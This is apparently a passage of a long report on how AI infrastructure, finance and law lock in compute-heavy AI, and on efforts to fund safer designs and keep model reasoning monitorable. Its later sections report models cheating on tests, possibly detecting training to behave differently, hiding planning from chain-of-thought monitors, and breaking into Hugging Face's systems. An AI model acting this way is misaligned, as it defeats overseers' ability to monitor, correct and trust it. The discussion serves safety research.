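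Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, worries about this pattern in science as a whole. If people mainly use AI to work faster within existing frameworks, those frameworks become more productive and harder to abandon. Mabrok also sees reason for hope, because an AI system has no career to protect and no years of training in one method to lose. It can also search old papers for ideas that went out of fashion, as mixture of experts did before its revival.

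AI agents could improve a rival architecture as well as they improve the dominant one, but only if someone assigns them to it. Suppose agents make the dominant architecture 11% more efficient in each round of work. A rival that began 20% more efficient but received no such work would fall behind after two rounds, and after five the dominant architecture would be 40% more efficient. A company that assigned agents to the rival would have to divert some of the chips it uses to improve the models it already sells.

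## Data centres, finance and law: commitments to compute-heavy AI

The chips a company would have to divert to a rival architecture sit in buildings with their own cooling, grid connections and power plants, and most of that equipment will outlast the chips by decades. IEA (2026) reports that the leading cloud and AI companies plan to invest $715 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres. That is 75% more than in 2025 and more than the whole American energy industry invested in 2024. The agency's forecasts imply $3.9 trillion of data-centre investment from 2026 to 2030.

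Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, a little over 1.5% of the world total. The IEA projects about 950 in 2030, with most of the increase coming from data centres built for AI. Its annual outlook in November put the 2030 figure at roughly 1,000 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Emissions should grow 70% by 2030, more slowly than electricity use (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026).

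The IEA expects data centres to cause about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035. That is as much as 44 coal plants like Ratcliffe would emit, but only about 2% of what the world's power stations will emit. The building boom is a modest commitment to carbon emissions but a much larger one to AI that needs a great deal of computing power.

### What is left after five years

McKinsey projects that about 60% of spending on AI infrastructure over five years will go on chips, servers and memory, 25% on power and cooling, and 15% on construction. Kshirsagar, a technology-policy lawyer at Princeton, cites these figures in *Lifespan of AI Chips*. Suppose a company spends 100 in those proportions and writes off each part evenly over the assumed lifetime given below.

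| What the money buys | Spent | Assumed life | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and memory | 60 | 5 years | 0 | 0 |
| Power and cooling equipment | 25 | 20 years | 19 | 12 |
| Construction | 15 | 35 years | 13 | 11 |
| Total | 100 | | 32 | 23 |

After five years, about 32 remains on the company's books, none of it in chips. The company can refill its hall, which already has power and cooling, with new chips for 60, while a newcomer has to spend 100. This gives the company a strong reason to buy more chips, but they need not be the same kind or run the same architecture.

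McKinsey's split leaves out power stations, which someone else often owns. The IEA estimates that an advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt and a mid-sized gas turbine about $1,650. Even with 50% extra capacity in reserve, the turbines would cost about $2,500 per kilowatt the data centre uses, roughly 5% of the cost of the data centre. The price of a gas plant will therefore matter little to a developer in a hurry, though the plant may run for decades after the first chips are gone.

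### How long do the chips last?

The five-year figure in the table is disputed. Kshirsagar argues that AI chips have a useful life of one to three years, while companies write them off over five or six. For every 100 spent, replacing the hardware would cost 20 a year if it lasted three years and 10 if it lasted six. Owners who assume six years therefore report higher profits now, and Kshirsagar worries that this lets them charge low prices while customers are choosing a supplier they will find hard to leave.

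The argument that AI chips have short useful lives rests on two claims. The first is an unnamed Google chip architect's estimate that heat and electrical stress wear out a busy chip in one to three years. The second is that new chips make old ones obsolete, since Nvidia's GB200 answers users' requests four to five times faster than its H100, which went on sale in 2022. But the cloud company CoreWeave said in late 2025 that its chips from 2020 were fully booked, and a Google executive said that Google's seven- and eight-year-old chips were still in constant use. Both companies benefit if investors believe that older chips stay useful. Companies' accounting assumptions also differ. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its figure from five years to five and a half.

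The method Erickson et al. used for coal plants also helps estimate how long AI chips will stay in use. An owner who has already paid for a chip compares only its running cost with what it earns. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.5 kilowatts, which costs 12 cents an hour at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. If it rents for $2 an hour, the price could fall by 90% and the owner would still do better to leave it on. But if the building has no spare power, the old chip uses electricity that a new one could use, and the owner may scrap it while it is still profitable. A chip's useful life therefore depends on whether chips or electricity are scarcer. Memory for AI chips has been short since late 2025, which favours keeping old chips, while long waits for grid connections favour replacing them.

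One to three years is probably too short an estimate of a chip's useful life in general, though a chip may earn much less in its fifth year than in its first. Even six years is short compared with the life of energy equipment. Chips resemble the cars in Erickson et al.'s study, which are expensive to scrap early but need replacing soon anyway.

### Layer by layer

Erickson et al. measured lock-in by equipment lifetime, the scale of investment, the cost of early replacement and the institutions that reinforce it. By these measures, lock-in differs greatly between the layers of AI.

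| Layer | Lifetime | Scale | Barrier to early replacement | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | 1 to 6 years, disputed | About 60% of spending | Low when the next purchase is due | Software and skills |
| Buildings and cooling | 20 to 35 years, if they suit later chips | About 40% of spending | High | Lenders and local taxes |
| Grid connections | Decades | In Texas, requests for 230 gigawatts | Very high, because a new one can take 5 to 10 years | Power companies that have built lines and substations |
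| Power plants | 30 to 40 years | 15 to 27 gigawatts of onsite gas by 2030 | High, because only fuel and upkeep remain to be paid | Supply contracts, gas companies |

Chips have the strongest software and skill lock-in and the weakest infrastructural lock-in. A grid connection has the weakest software and skill lock-in, because it can supply any electrical equipment, but it has the strongest infrastructural lock-in and is the layer companies find hardest to replace. Requests for grid connections in Texas total 230 gigawatts, nearly three times the state's record peak demand. Many of these requests will not lead to a connection, but a newcomer may wait years for the working connection that another company already has.

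Buildings are less flexible than they appear in the table. The power AI servers draw in a given space rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise fourfold again by 2027. A rack the size of a refrigerator could then draw as much power as 65 households at their peak. A hall designed for air cooling in 2022 may need new pipes, wiring and even floors before it can hold such racks. If that keeps happening, many halls will lose much of their value well before 20 years have passed.

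Erickson et al. measured scale by how much one scenario exceeded another. The nearest equivalent for AI is in the IEA's 2025 report. In its central case, data centres use about 1,200 terawatt-hours in 2035. With the same demand for AI but more efficient models and chips, they use about 970. The difference, around a fifth, is a rough measure of avoidable scale. None of the published scenarios the agency uses has developers switching to an approach that needs far less computing, so nobody has estimated the excess that matters most for AI designs.

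The long-lived layers therefore favour AI that uses a lot of computing power, almost regardless of its architecture. A company that replaced transformers with a recurrent design would keep its halls, connections and power contracts, but most of those assets would be useless if it switched to something that ran on a laptop.

### Gas plants for AI

American developers had 378 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity planned or under construction in August 2026, 50% more than six months earlier, according to Martos in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*. Oil & Gas Watch's *AI boom makes U.S. top builder of new gas-fired power plants* (2026) reports that 189 gigawatts of this would power data centres directly. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF counted 181 gigawatts, 165 of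 them American, and warns that the count is not a forecast.

The IEA expects far less, between 15 and 27 gigawatts of onsite gas at data centres worldwide by 2030. It tracked projects totalling 50 gigawatts by satellite, and in February 2026 three quarters of that capacity showed no sign of work on the ground. A new turbine can take about five years to arrive. Because turbines break down and need servicing, a data centre that relies on them has to install 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses. With less reliable turbines, the electricity costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour in the United States, while large factories in Texas or Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. Developers consider onsite gas anyway because a data centre takes one or two years to build and a grid connection may take five or more.

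Committed emissions depend heavily on how much gas capacity developers build. A gas turbine of the kind the IEA assumes emits about half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. The 15 to 27 gigawatts would meet 9 to 20 gigawatts of demand after allowing for reserves. If the data centres drew 70% of that on average, the plants would emit 1 to 2 billion tonnes over 35 years. If developers built all 189 gigawatts and ran them the same way, the total would be about 13 billion tonnes, a tenth of the lower estimate of what the world can still emit while keeping warming below 1.5°C.

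The lower range looks more likely for 2030, but projects that get past the early stages tend to survive. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) shows that in 2025 American developers cancelled only 1.5 of the 51.6 gigawatts of fossil power plants they had planned at the start of the year. Texas, which has about a third of the planned gas capacity, may be an exception. Its governor, who used to support the industry, halted construction of new data centres in August 2026.

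A gas plant also doesn't have to run throughout its working life. The largest data centre to have used onsite gas as its main power supply, in Tennessee, started with more than 400 megawatts of turbines and cut back once it had a grid connection and batteries. Other developers say their turbines will supply power until they connect to the grid, then serve as backup. British gas plants are also moving towards a backup role, but owners of gas plants in Ontario have pressed to keep theirs running.

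Technology companies also signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025. Whether this clean power displaces gas depends on how AI developers respond to it. In *Power Couple?*, Gui and Dai (2026) model a government that chooses how much clean power to provide and a developer that then chooses how capable to make its AI. In an example where making the AI 10% more capable takes 21% more electricity, the result depends on how much more customers would pay for it. If they would pay 25% more, the developer builds the most capable AI it can and burns gas for whatever clean power doesn't cover. Extra wind and solar farms then support more AI without ending the use of gas. If customers would pay only 10% more, energy costs limit how capable the developer makes its AI, and enough clean power can replace gas entirely. Gui and Dai think the first case may describe today's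 leading developers. Their model covers a single period, so it can show why a company would choose gas but not how long that choice would bind it.

### Debts, contracts and taxes

Until recently the largest technology companies paid for data centres out of their own earnings. AI companies issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025, and in 2026 the largest technology companies will invest almost all the cash their businesses generate. Lenders expect repayment on fixed dates, so borrowers have to keep selling computing power or find another use for the data centres.

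The commitments behind a single data centre can differ widely in length. Meta is building one called Hyperion in Louisiana with the investment firm Blue Owl. The bonds that finance it fall due in 2049, but Meta has committed to lease the site for only four years at first, with options to extend, and has guaranteed part of its value for 16 years. In August 2025 state regulators approved three new gas plants to power it, with a combined capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts. Meta's contract for the electricity lasts 15 years, while the plants should last 30 or more. If Meta left when that contract ended, the local power company would look for another large user, or its other customers could have to pay for the plants.

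Long contracts can also help a rival technology overcome lock-in. Data-centre companies have signed conditional agreements for 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 at the end of 2024. Meta has one with TerraPower for eight sodium-cooled Natrium plants. No customer in the 1960s made a comparable commitment to a rival of the light-water reactor. The first small reactors should start up around 2030, and a customer that signs for one is betting that it will still need vast amounts of steady power in the 2050s.

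Local governments also depend on data centres. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that the industry supplied up to 31% of local revenue in places where it was well established. Much of the money comes from a yearly tax on the computers, whose taxable value falls quickly as they age, so a county's income depends on companies buying expensive new equipment every few years. An AI method that needed a tenth of the hardware would reduce the tax revenue available for its schools. At least 37 American states also offer data centres tax breaks, so many states give up revenue to attract facilities that their counties then rely on.

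National strategies add to this by measuring AI in data centres and chips. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. China registered 42 clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips each in 2025, and India added tax incentives in its 2026 budget. But governments can change course fairly cheaply at this stage. China's president has warned against building too many data centres, and developers there have cancelled many projects. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 and has only recently begun to allow more.

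### Laws that count computation

Legislators wanted to identify the most powerful AI models before they caused harm, so they chose a measure that developers can estimate in advance, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications). Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

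DeepSeek-V3 shows how an architecture can move a model across such a line. Training takes about six operations per token for each learned number in use, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and its mixture of experts uses 37 billion learned numbers for each token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the EU's threshold. If the model had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, training would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the threshold.

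Other changes in method would affect the two laws differently.

| Change in method | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training that needs less computation for the same ability | Can fall below the line | Can fall below the line |
| A small model learns from a large model's answers | Computation spent producing the answers can count | Not mentioned |
| The model does more computing each time it answers | Not counted | Not counted |
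| Training with whole-number arithmetic | Not counted | Counted |
| Spiking or other unusual hardware | Unclear | Unclear |

The third row matters most at present. Developers have improved their models partly by letting them work longer on each problem, and customers can add to this by running many copies at once, but neither changes the training total. Neither threshold depends on how a model reasons, so a design that made its reasoning harder for people to follow would face the same duties as one that did not.

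The EU can adjust its threshold fairly easily. The European Commission may change the number, or add other measures, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or member governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The Commission can also put a model that falls below the threshold in the same category as those above it, based on its test results or number of users. This resembles how members of the Montreal Protocol tighten limits on a chemical already on their list. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and can recommend changes, but the legislature has to pass them.

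These laws mostly exempt models trained with little computation, so if anything they give developers a slight reason to use less. The old American licensing rules, by contrast, entrenched water-cooled reactors, because developers of reactors without water had to request exemptions from rules that did not fit their designs. The danger with the AI laws is closer to what happened with HFCs, which the Montreal Protocol did not control for decades because they contained no chlorine. A powerful model trained with little computation could spread widely before anyone updated the rules.

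### If the customers do not come

All these commitments assume that somebody will eventually pay for the computing power. The consulting firm Bain estimated in September 2025 that by 2030 AI companies would fall $800 billion a year short of the revenue they need. Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI gained about $0.5 trillion in market value between March and October 2025 and lost almost all of it by February 2026. Further losses could leave data centres half empty and power plants idle.

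Around 2000, equipment makers lent telephone companies money to buy equipment. The American maker Lucent offered $8.1 billion of such financing, equal to 24% of its revenue. Forty-seven local telephone companies went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. Kshirsagar calculates that Nvidia's investments and financing commitments to its customers reached about $110 billion in 2025, or 67% of its yearly revenue. The telephone companies' optical fibre lasted for decades, so the firms that bought it cheaply could build on it, whereas three-year-old AI chips would be much less useful to a newcomer.

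Kshirsagar's comparison is convincing for chips but leaves out the other layers. Halls, grid connections and gas plants would still work and, like fibre, would be sold to new owners at a discount. In the example above, a buyer who paid 10 for the remaining 32 could start a new AI business for 70 instead of 100. That buyer might well want to try a different architecture, but would have little reason to try one that left the building empty. Lenders would bear the losses, and in places like Louisiana households might too.

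An architecture much more efficient than the transformer could cause such a collapse, but recent evidence suggests it would probably fill the same data centres. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, yet the electricity used by AI data centres rose by 50% in 2025. People used the savings to do more, including tasks that use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple question.

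## Funding alternative AI designs: can a safer design be made competitive?

A company selling a different kind of AI could run it in the same data centres, but it would start with a worse product and few customers. Solar panels were in that position in 1975, and governments gave them a protected niche, a market or budget in which a new technology can improve before it has to compete on price. Since 2024, governments and charities have created small niches for AI designs that their inventors expect to be safer.

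The reasoning behind these niches goes back to 2002, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up safer or protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones. A vaccine against an engineered virus, for example, is far more useful the year before somebody releases the virus than the year after. The argument holds even if nobody can stop a dangerous technology for good, as long as people can affect which technologies come first.

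An online discussion, *Which paths to powerful AI should be boosted?*, applied the idea to AI. The safer paths it suggests include language models that ordinary software directs step by step, and systems that learn from feedback on their reasoning steps instead of their final results. Copying a human brain into a computer might be safer still, but it is very unlikely to arrive first, so it fails the second requirement, that the safer path not cost much more than the others. The hope is to push a safer path far enough ahead that even researchers with no interest in safety switch to it. In Arthur's model, that means getting the safer path past the threshold at which every new user chooses it, and a small payment can do that only near the start.

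### Scientist AI

LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, is the best-funded attempt to build a safer kind of AI from different principles. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces the danger to how companies train language models. The models first learn to imitate human writing, which is full of human drives. Companies then reward them for answers that people like, which teaches them to influence people. This can produce "implicit agency", or goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. The paper proposes an alternative, Scientist AI, which would predict what agents do without being an agent itself.

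The first step is to change the training data. Software would relabel most text as a claim, recording who made it and when. The system would then estimate how likely the claim is to be true, given all the evidence. Suppose the system is 5% confident that a pill works, then reads an advertisement for it. If the seller is 95% likely to run the advertisement when the pill works and 90% likely when it doesn't, the system's confidence should rise only to 5.3%. A published trial that found a benefit might be 80% likely to appear if the pill worked and 5% likely if it didn't, which should raise the system's confidence from 5% to 46%. In the same way, the system would treat a story about a robot that begs not to be switched off as evidence about what people write, not as behavior to copy.

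For harder questions, a second component proposes intermediate statements that people can read, such as the steps of a proof, and the system averages its answer over several of them.

The second change, proposed by Bengio and colleagues, is that training never depends on what happens in the world because of an answer. The system learns only by explaining a fixed set of evidence. If developers instead rewarded a system whenever its forecast of a bank failure came true, it could raise its score by predicting a failure so publicly that customers rushed to withdraw their money.

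Separate software would handle any actions. Before each one, it would use the predictor to compare the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, with and without the action. Raising the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% increases the log-odds by 2.3, while raising it from 0.10% to 0.11% increases them by about 0.1. A guardrail that allows a maximum increase of 1 would block the first action and allow the second.

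The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause a chosen harm despite the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Untrained predictors with random settings can be grouped by how well they happen to fit the evidence. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines if C is assumed to have a limit. Showing that both numbers are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly.

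They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a single network would make all 10,000 judgements. If it failed to recognise, say, slowly growing emotional dependence, one mistake would make the rest likely, so the real R could be far larger than the example suggests.

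The theorem also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or any agent that people build on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the software that relabels the data but have not finished a method for relabeling it. Researchers could show that R is not small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small. The argument for Scientist AI is careful, but the design's main assumptions still need to be tested in experiments.

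LawZero has also published experiments on ordinary models. In one study it lists, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect, often with perfect accuracy, when researchers had disturbed their internal calculations. Some of these disturbances resemble a common training technique, so a model might use them to recognise that it is in training and behave differently.

### From rival to guardrail

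Bengio began the work in the spring of 2024 (Patriquin, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, 2026). LawZero incorporated in May 2025 (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). It launched a month later with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025). In August 2025 it announced a grant from the Gates Foundation (LawZero, 2025), and by July 2026 it had about 40 staff.

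In September 2026, about three months before LawZero's first $30 million was due to run out, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million (about US$215 million) in new support (LawZero, 2026). The money will pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computing equipment in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). Canada's AI minister justified it partly as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". Solar power's sponsors also had mixed motives, such as reducing dependence on imported oil. Having several motives probably makes LawZero's support more secure, because it does not rely on every government accepting Bengio's view of the danger.

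LawZero's immediate goal is to build a guardrail that attaches to other companies' models. Its managers told Patriquin that they might one day build a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude, but they have not settled on a product. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would not have to compete with the leading models for customers, and its market would grow with theirs.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of prediction, but customers also want AI that acts for them. LawZero is now researching such systems, which the paper's theorem does not cover.

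### Safeguarded AI

The British research agency ARIA gave £59 million to a different approach, its Safeguarded AI programme, in which the AI can stay opaque as long as it provides a proof that its work is safe. The original plan came from the programme's first director, David Dalrymple, known as davidad. According to *ASI Safety*, a chapter by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, language models would help write a detailed simulation of the world, people would set safety limits inside it, and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) would show that an AI never crosses them.

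For example, a water tank holds 100 litres, its pump adds at most 5 litres a minute, and a sensor reads the level once a minute to within 2 litres. An AI proposes to run the pump only when the reading is below 93. The true level is then below 95, so after a minute of pumping it is still below 100. At 93 or above, the pump stays off and the level can't rise. The tank therefore never overflows. No amount of testing could establish that, and nobody has to trust the AI, because a small separate program can check the proof.

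The proof depends on the description of the tank. If the pump can actually add 8 litres a minute, or rain gets in, the tank can overflow even though every step of the proof is correct. Engineers can describe how a pump behaves, but nobody has a comparable description of a city or a conversation with a patient.

The programme had three parts. One would build tools for writing descriptions and checking proofs, another would develop the AI, and the third would apply the results. In June 2025 ARIA invited teams to bid to lead the main phase of the AI work, with a budget of £18 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). That would have paid for about four final training runs at DeepSeek-V3's price of $5.6 million each, with nothing left for staff or experiments.

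ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. According to ARIA (2025), Dalrymple had come to think that it would probably choose no winner, because the leading companies' models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. He based this on the last four or five models rather than one impressive release. Within the following year, AI agents rewrote Bun, which suggests that he was right about writing code, though a specialised team might still have found methods that the companies overlooked.

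ARIA moved its effort to the tools, which become more useful as other people's models improve. Nora Ammann has since taken over from Dalrymple, and the programme's founding document is now in its second version. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the first version set out to show that leading AI models could create economic value in fields where safety is critical. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first uses. So both ARIA and LawZero now plan to build on the leading models before trying to replace them.

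### Making a model reason in text

Other researchers are changing the transformer so that it puts more of its reasoning into words. A transformer normally passes every token through all its layers, even when the next word is obvious, and it can use the spare layers to prepare later parts of its answer without writing anything down. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, by researchers working with the AI safety group Geodesic Research, proposes that the model stop at an earlier layer when the next word is easy to predict. The model would then have less room for hidden planning and would have to write down more of its reasoning.

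They added this ability to a small model with 28 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They then gave it 50 school mathematics problems and had GPT-5 rate how coherent its answers were.

| Setting | Tokens that stopped early | Layer computation saved | Coherence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 8.9 |
| Mildest | 37% | 4.6% | 8.5 |
| The researchers' choice | 47% | 6.4% | 7.5 |
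| Most aggressive | 59% | 22.4% | 1.1 |

At the researchers' chosen setting, the model still did about 94% of its hidden computation. The experiment showed that the mechanism works, but it did not test whether the written reasoning became more complete or more honest. The researchers had not finished a further stage of training, which would reward the model for stopping even earlier. They also worry that the model might write filler to gain time and then justify a decision it had already made.

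The design appeals partly because it saves computation, so companies might adopt it to cut costs. But a model that wrote 10% more text to make up for the missing layers would lose the whole 6.4% saving. Companies would adopt the design for cost alone only if the saving were larger or the extra text shorter.

### The sceptics and the solar analogy

Some AI safety researchers doubt the strategy of funding alternative designs. They describe a recurring pattern in which a harmful technology is so profitable that nobody wants to give it up. Reformers then try to invent a fundamentally different technology that does the same job slightly less well, instead of reducing the harm directly, adding safeguards or regulating the existing one. The sceptics think such a rival is very hard to make competitive and that the other options have a better record. They also suspect that people overrate their power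 to steer technology because steering it sounds admirable. Plastic billiard balls spared elephants, for example, but they replaced ivory ones because they were much cheaper.

Critics of this view reply that wind and solar power were deliberate alternatives and have made a large difference. The sceptics answer that solar still supplies little of the world's energy, as opposed to its electricity, and that subsidies may not have caused its success. The argument about subsidies is weaker, because government support did much to lower solar's price. The argument about energy is stronger, since wind and solar still supply less than a tenth of the world's total and fossil fuel use reached a record high in 2025. Solar shows that governments can make an alternative cheap, but not yet that doing so removes the harm.

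A narrower objection, and a harder one to answer, is that even if steering can work, the same money might do more good spent on testing and monitoring today's models. That depends on how likely those safeguards are to fail. If they might fail completely, a small budget for an alternative design is useful as insurance, even if that design never becomes the most popular.

AI agents may also make early research on alternative designs more valuable. Once agents can do most of the engineering, people could switch to an alternative much faster if they already had a detailed plan for it. Epoch AI's experiment and Karpathy's small language model both suggest that agents are better at refining a design than inventing one, so they would help much more with a prototype that has a good set of tests than with a vague idea. People would still have to assign agents to the alternative while humans controlled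 the AI companies' systems.

### The target keeps moving

Suppose a safer design needs four times as much computation as the leading design to do the same work. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold improvement each year. At a threefold rate, the safer design is ln 4 / ln 3 = 1.26 years behind, or about 15 months. If it also improves threefold a year, it stays 15 months behind, so it has to improve faster to catch up. If the leading design improves r-fold a year and the safer design improves s-fold, the safer design catches up after ln 4 / ln(s/r) years.

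The latest estimate, from the International Energy Agency, is that the energy needed for an AI task falls tenfold or more each year. This includes gains from better chips as well as better methods.

| Rival's yearly improvement | Time to catch up if the leader improves threefold | Time to catch up if the leader improves tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Never | Never |
| 4-fold | 4.8 years | Never |
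| 6-fold | 2 years | Never |
| 12-fold | 1 year | 7.6 years |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 2 years |

At the tenfold rate, the rival is only about seven months behind but has much more to do to close the gap. Solar could catch up with coal power more easily because the cost of coal power changed slowly.

The calculation is too pessimistic for a rival that can borrow the leader's improvements. Scientist AI would be a neural network and could use the same chips and much of the same software. If the leader improves threefold a year, and a twofold gain comes from advances both designs can use, the rival needs only a further 1.5-fold gain of its own each year to keep pace. With a threefold gain of its own each year, it would close the gap in two years. A spiking network on unusual chips could borrow much less.

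Funding limits how quickly researchers can improve a rival design. The leading cloud and AI companies plan to invest $715 billion in 2026.

| Programme | Money | Time the leading companies take to invest as much |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero at its launch | $30 million | 22 minutes |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million, about $80 million | 1 hour |
| LawZero's Canadian and German funding | Up to $215 million | Under 3 hours |
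| Advanced Machine Intelligence | $1.03 billion | Under 13 hours |

The last is a commercial start-up founded by Yann LeCun, another deep learning pioneer, that is building AI meant to handle the physical world better than ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) lists Nvidia among its investors. When the company was less than three months old, it raised nearly five times LawZero's new funding, so investors will fund an unusual design if they expect it to sell.

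Much of the $715 billion buys equipment for serving customers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending. But buyers of the first light-water reactors were also paying for equipment, and building two rival reactors would have cost nearly a tenth as much as those plants. LawZero's new funding and Safeguarded AI together come to about 0.04% of one year's AI investment. That can pay for theory, prototypes and tests, but not for improving a full-sized model 20-fold each year.

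### Customers who need something else

The first buyers of solar cells used them to power satellites and remote telephone masts, where coal power was not an option. A safer AI design likewise has a better chance where customers want something that general ability does not provide.

Formal proof is valuable wherever mistakes are expensive to fix. In 1994 a division error in Intel's Pentium chip cost the company $475 million, and chip makers now routinely use formal proof on such circuits. An AI that designed a slightly slower circuit but proved it correct could outcompete a more capable AI that offered no proof. Microelectronics and security software also suit ARIA's method because people can specify exactly what a circuit or program should do.

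Liability could create a market for guardrails. Suppose an AI agent saves a company $1 on each transaction, but one transaction in 10,000 goes wrong and leaves it liable for $50,000. The average loss is $5, so the company is $4 worse off per transaction. A guardrail that stopped 90% of the bad transactions and wrongly blocked 5% of the good ones would cut the average loss to 50 cents and the average saving to 95 cents. The company would then gain 45 cents per transaction, before paying for the guardrail, even if the guardrail could not do the agent's job itself.

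Patriquin reports that major insurers have been reluctant to cover losses from AI. Andrew Forde of the consultancy KPMG told him that people trust a bridge because an engineer signed the drawings and inspectors keep checking it, and that AI has nothing equivalent. If insurers or regulators required an independent check, every AI company would have to pay for one, just as refrigerator makers had to pay for new coolants once nobody could sell CFCs. An agreement among AI companies not to use a riskier design would have a similar effect.

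LawZero would still have competitors in this market, because a company can use one ordinary language model to check another. Scientist AI would have to catch more harm, or LawZero would have to persuade insurers that an ordinary model might share the faults of the system it is checking. Scientist AI would also have to understand what the system it checks is doing. A guardrail can be worse than an agent at writing software and still recognise that a command deletes the company's backups, but it may miss the danger in a plan that only a much more capable system could have devised.

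## Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra: the dispute over AI reasoning that people can read

An AI system is easier to check when it writes out its plan before acting. Today's leading language models write pages of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. Companies run automated monitors that read this text and flag signs of misconduct. A model's monitorability is how well an overseer can use its written reasoning and actions to tell what it is doing and why.

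The ability to monitor AI reasoning came about largely by luck. Companies adopted chains of thought because they made models more capable, and the transformer happens to need them for long reasoning. A design that didn't need them might perform better and be much harder to oversee. OpenAI took a small step towards such a design with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In the dispute over that step, people are trying to steer an AI architecture before the industry comes to depend on it.

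### Why transformers have to write out long reasoning

During a single pass through a transformer, information moves up from one layer to the next and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain that a result from a late layer can reach an early one only through written text. The model writes a token, reads it along with everything before it, and starts again from the bottom layer.

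Some calculations force a model of fixed depth to write down intermediate results. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number, and repeating this 500 times. Nobody knows a shortcut when the divisor is well chosen, so each step has to wait for the one before it. Even if each layer could do one step, which is a generous assumption, a model with 100 layers would get through only 100 steps per pass. It would have to write down the results of steps 100, 200, 300 and 400 before reaching the answer, and anyone could read them.

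A model that has to write out its reasoning could in principle use words as a private code that people can't understand. In practice, models first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and they mostly keep using words as people do. Models also write out reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this habit from necessity because further training might easily remove the habit, whereas a model that stopped writing during a hard enough task would fail.

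OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can work far better than watching only its actions and answers. Models that cheat on a test have often said so in their reasoning, in plain words such as "Let's hack". The reasoning also helps investigators after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, said that losing the chains of thought "would have greatly undermined our investigation", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’*.

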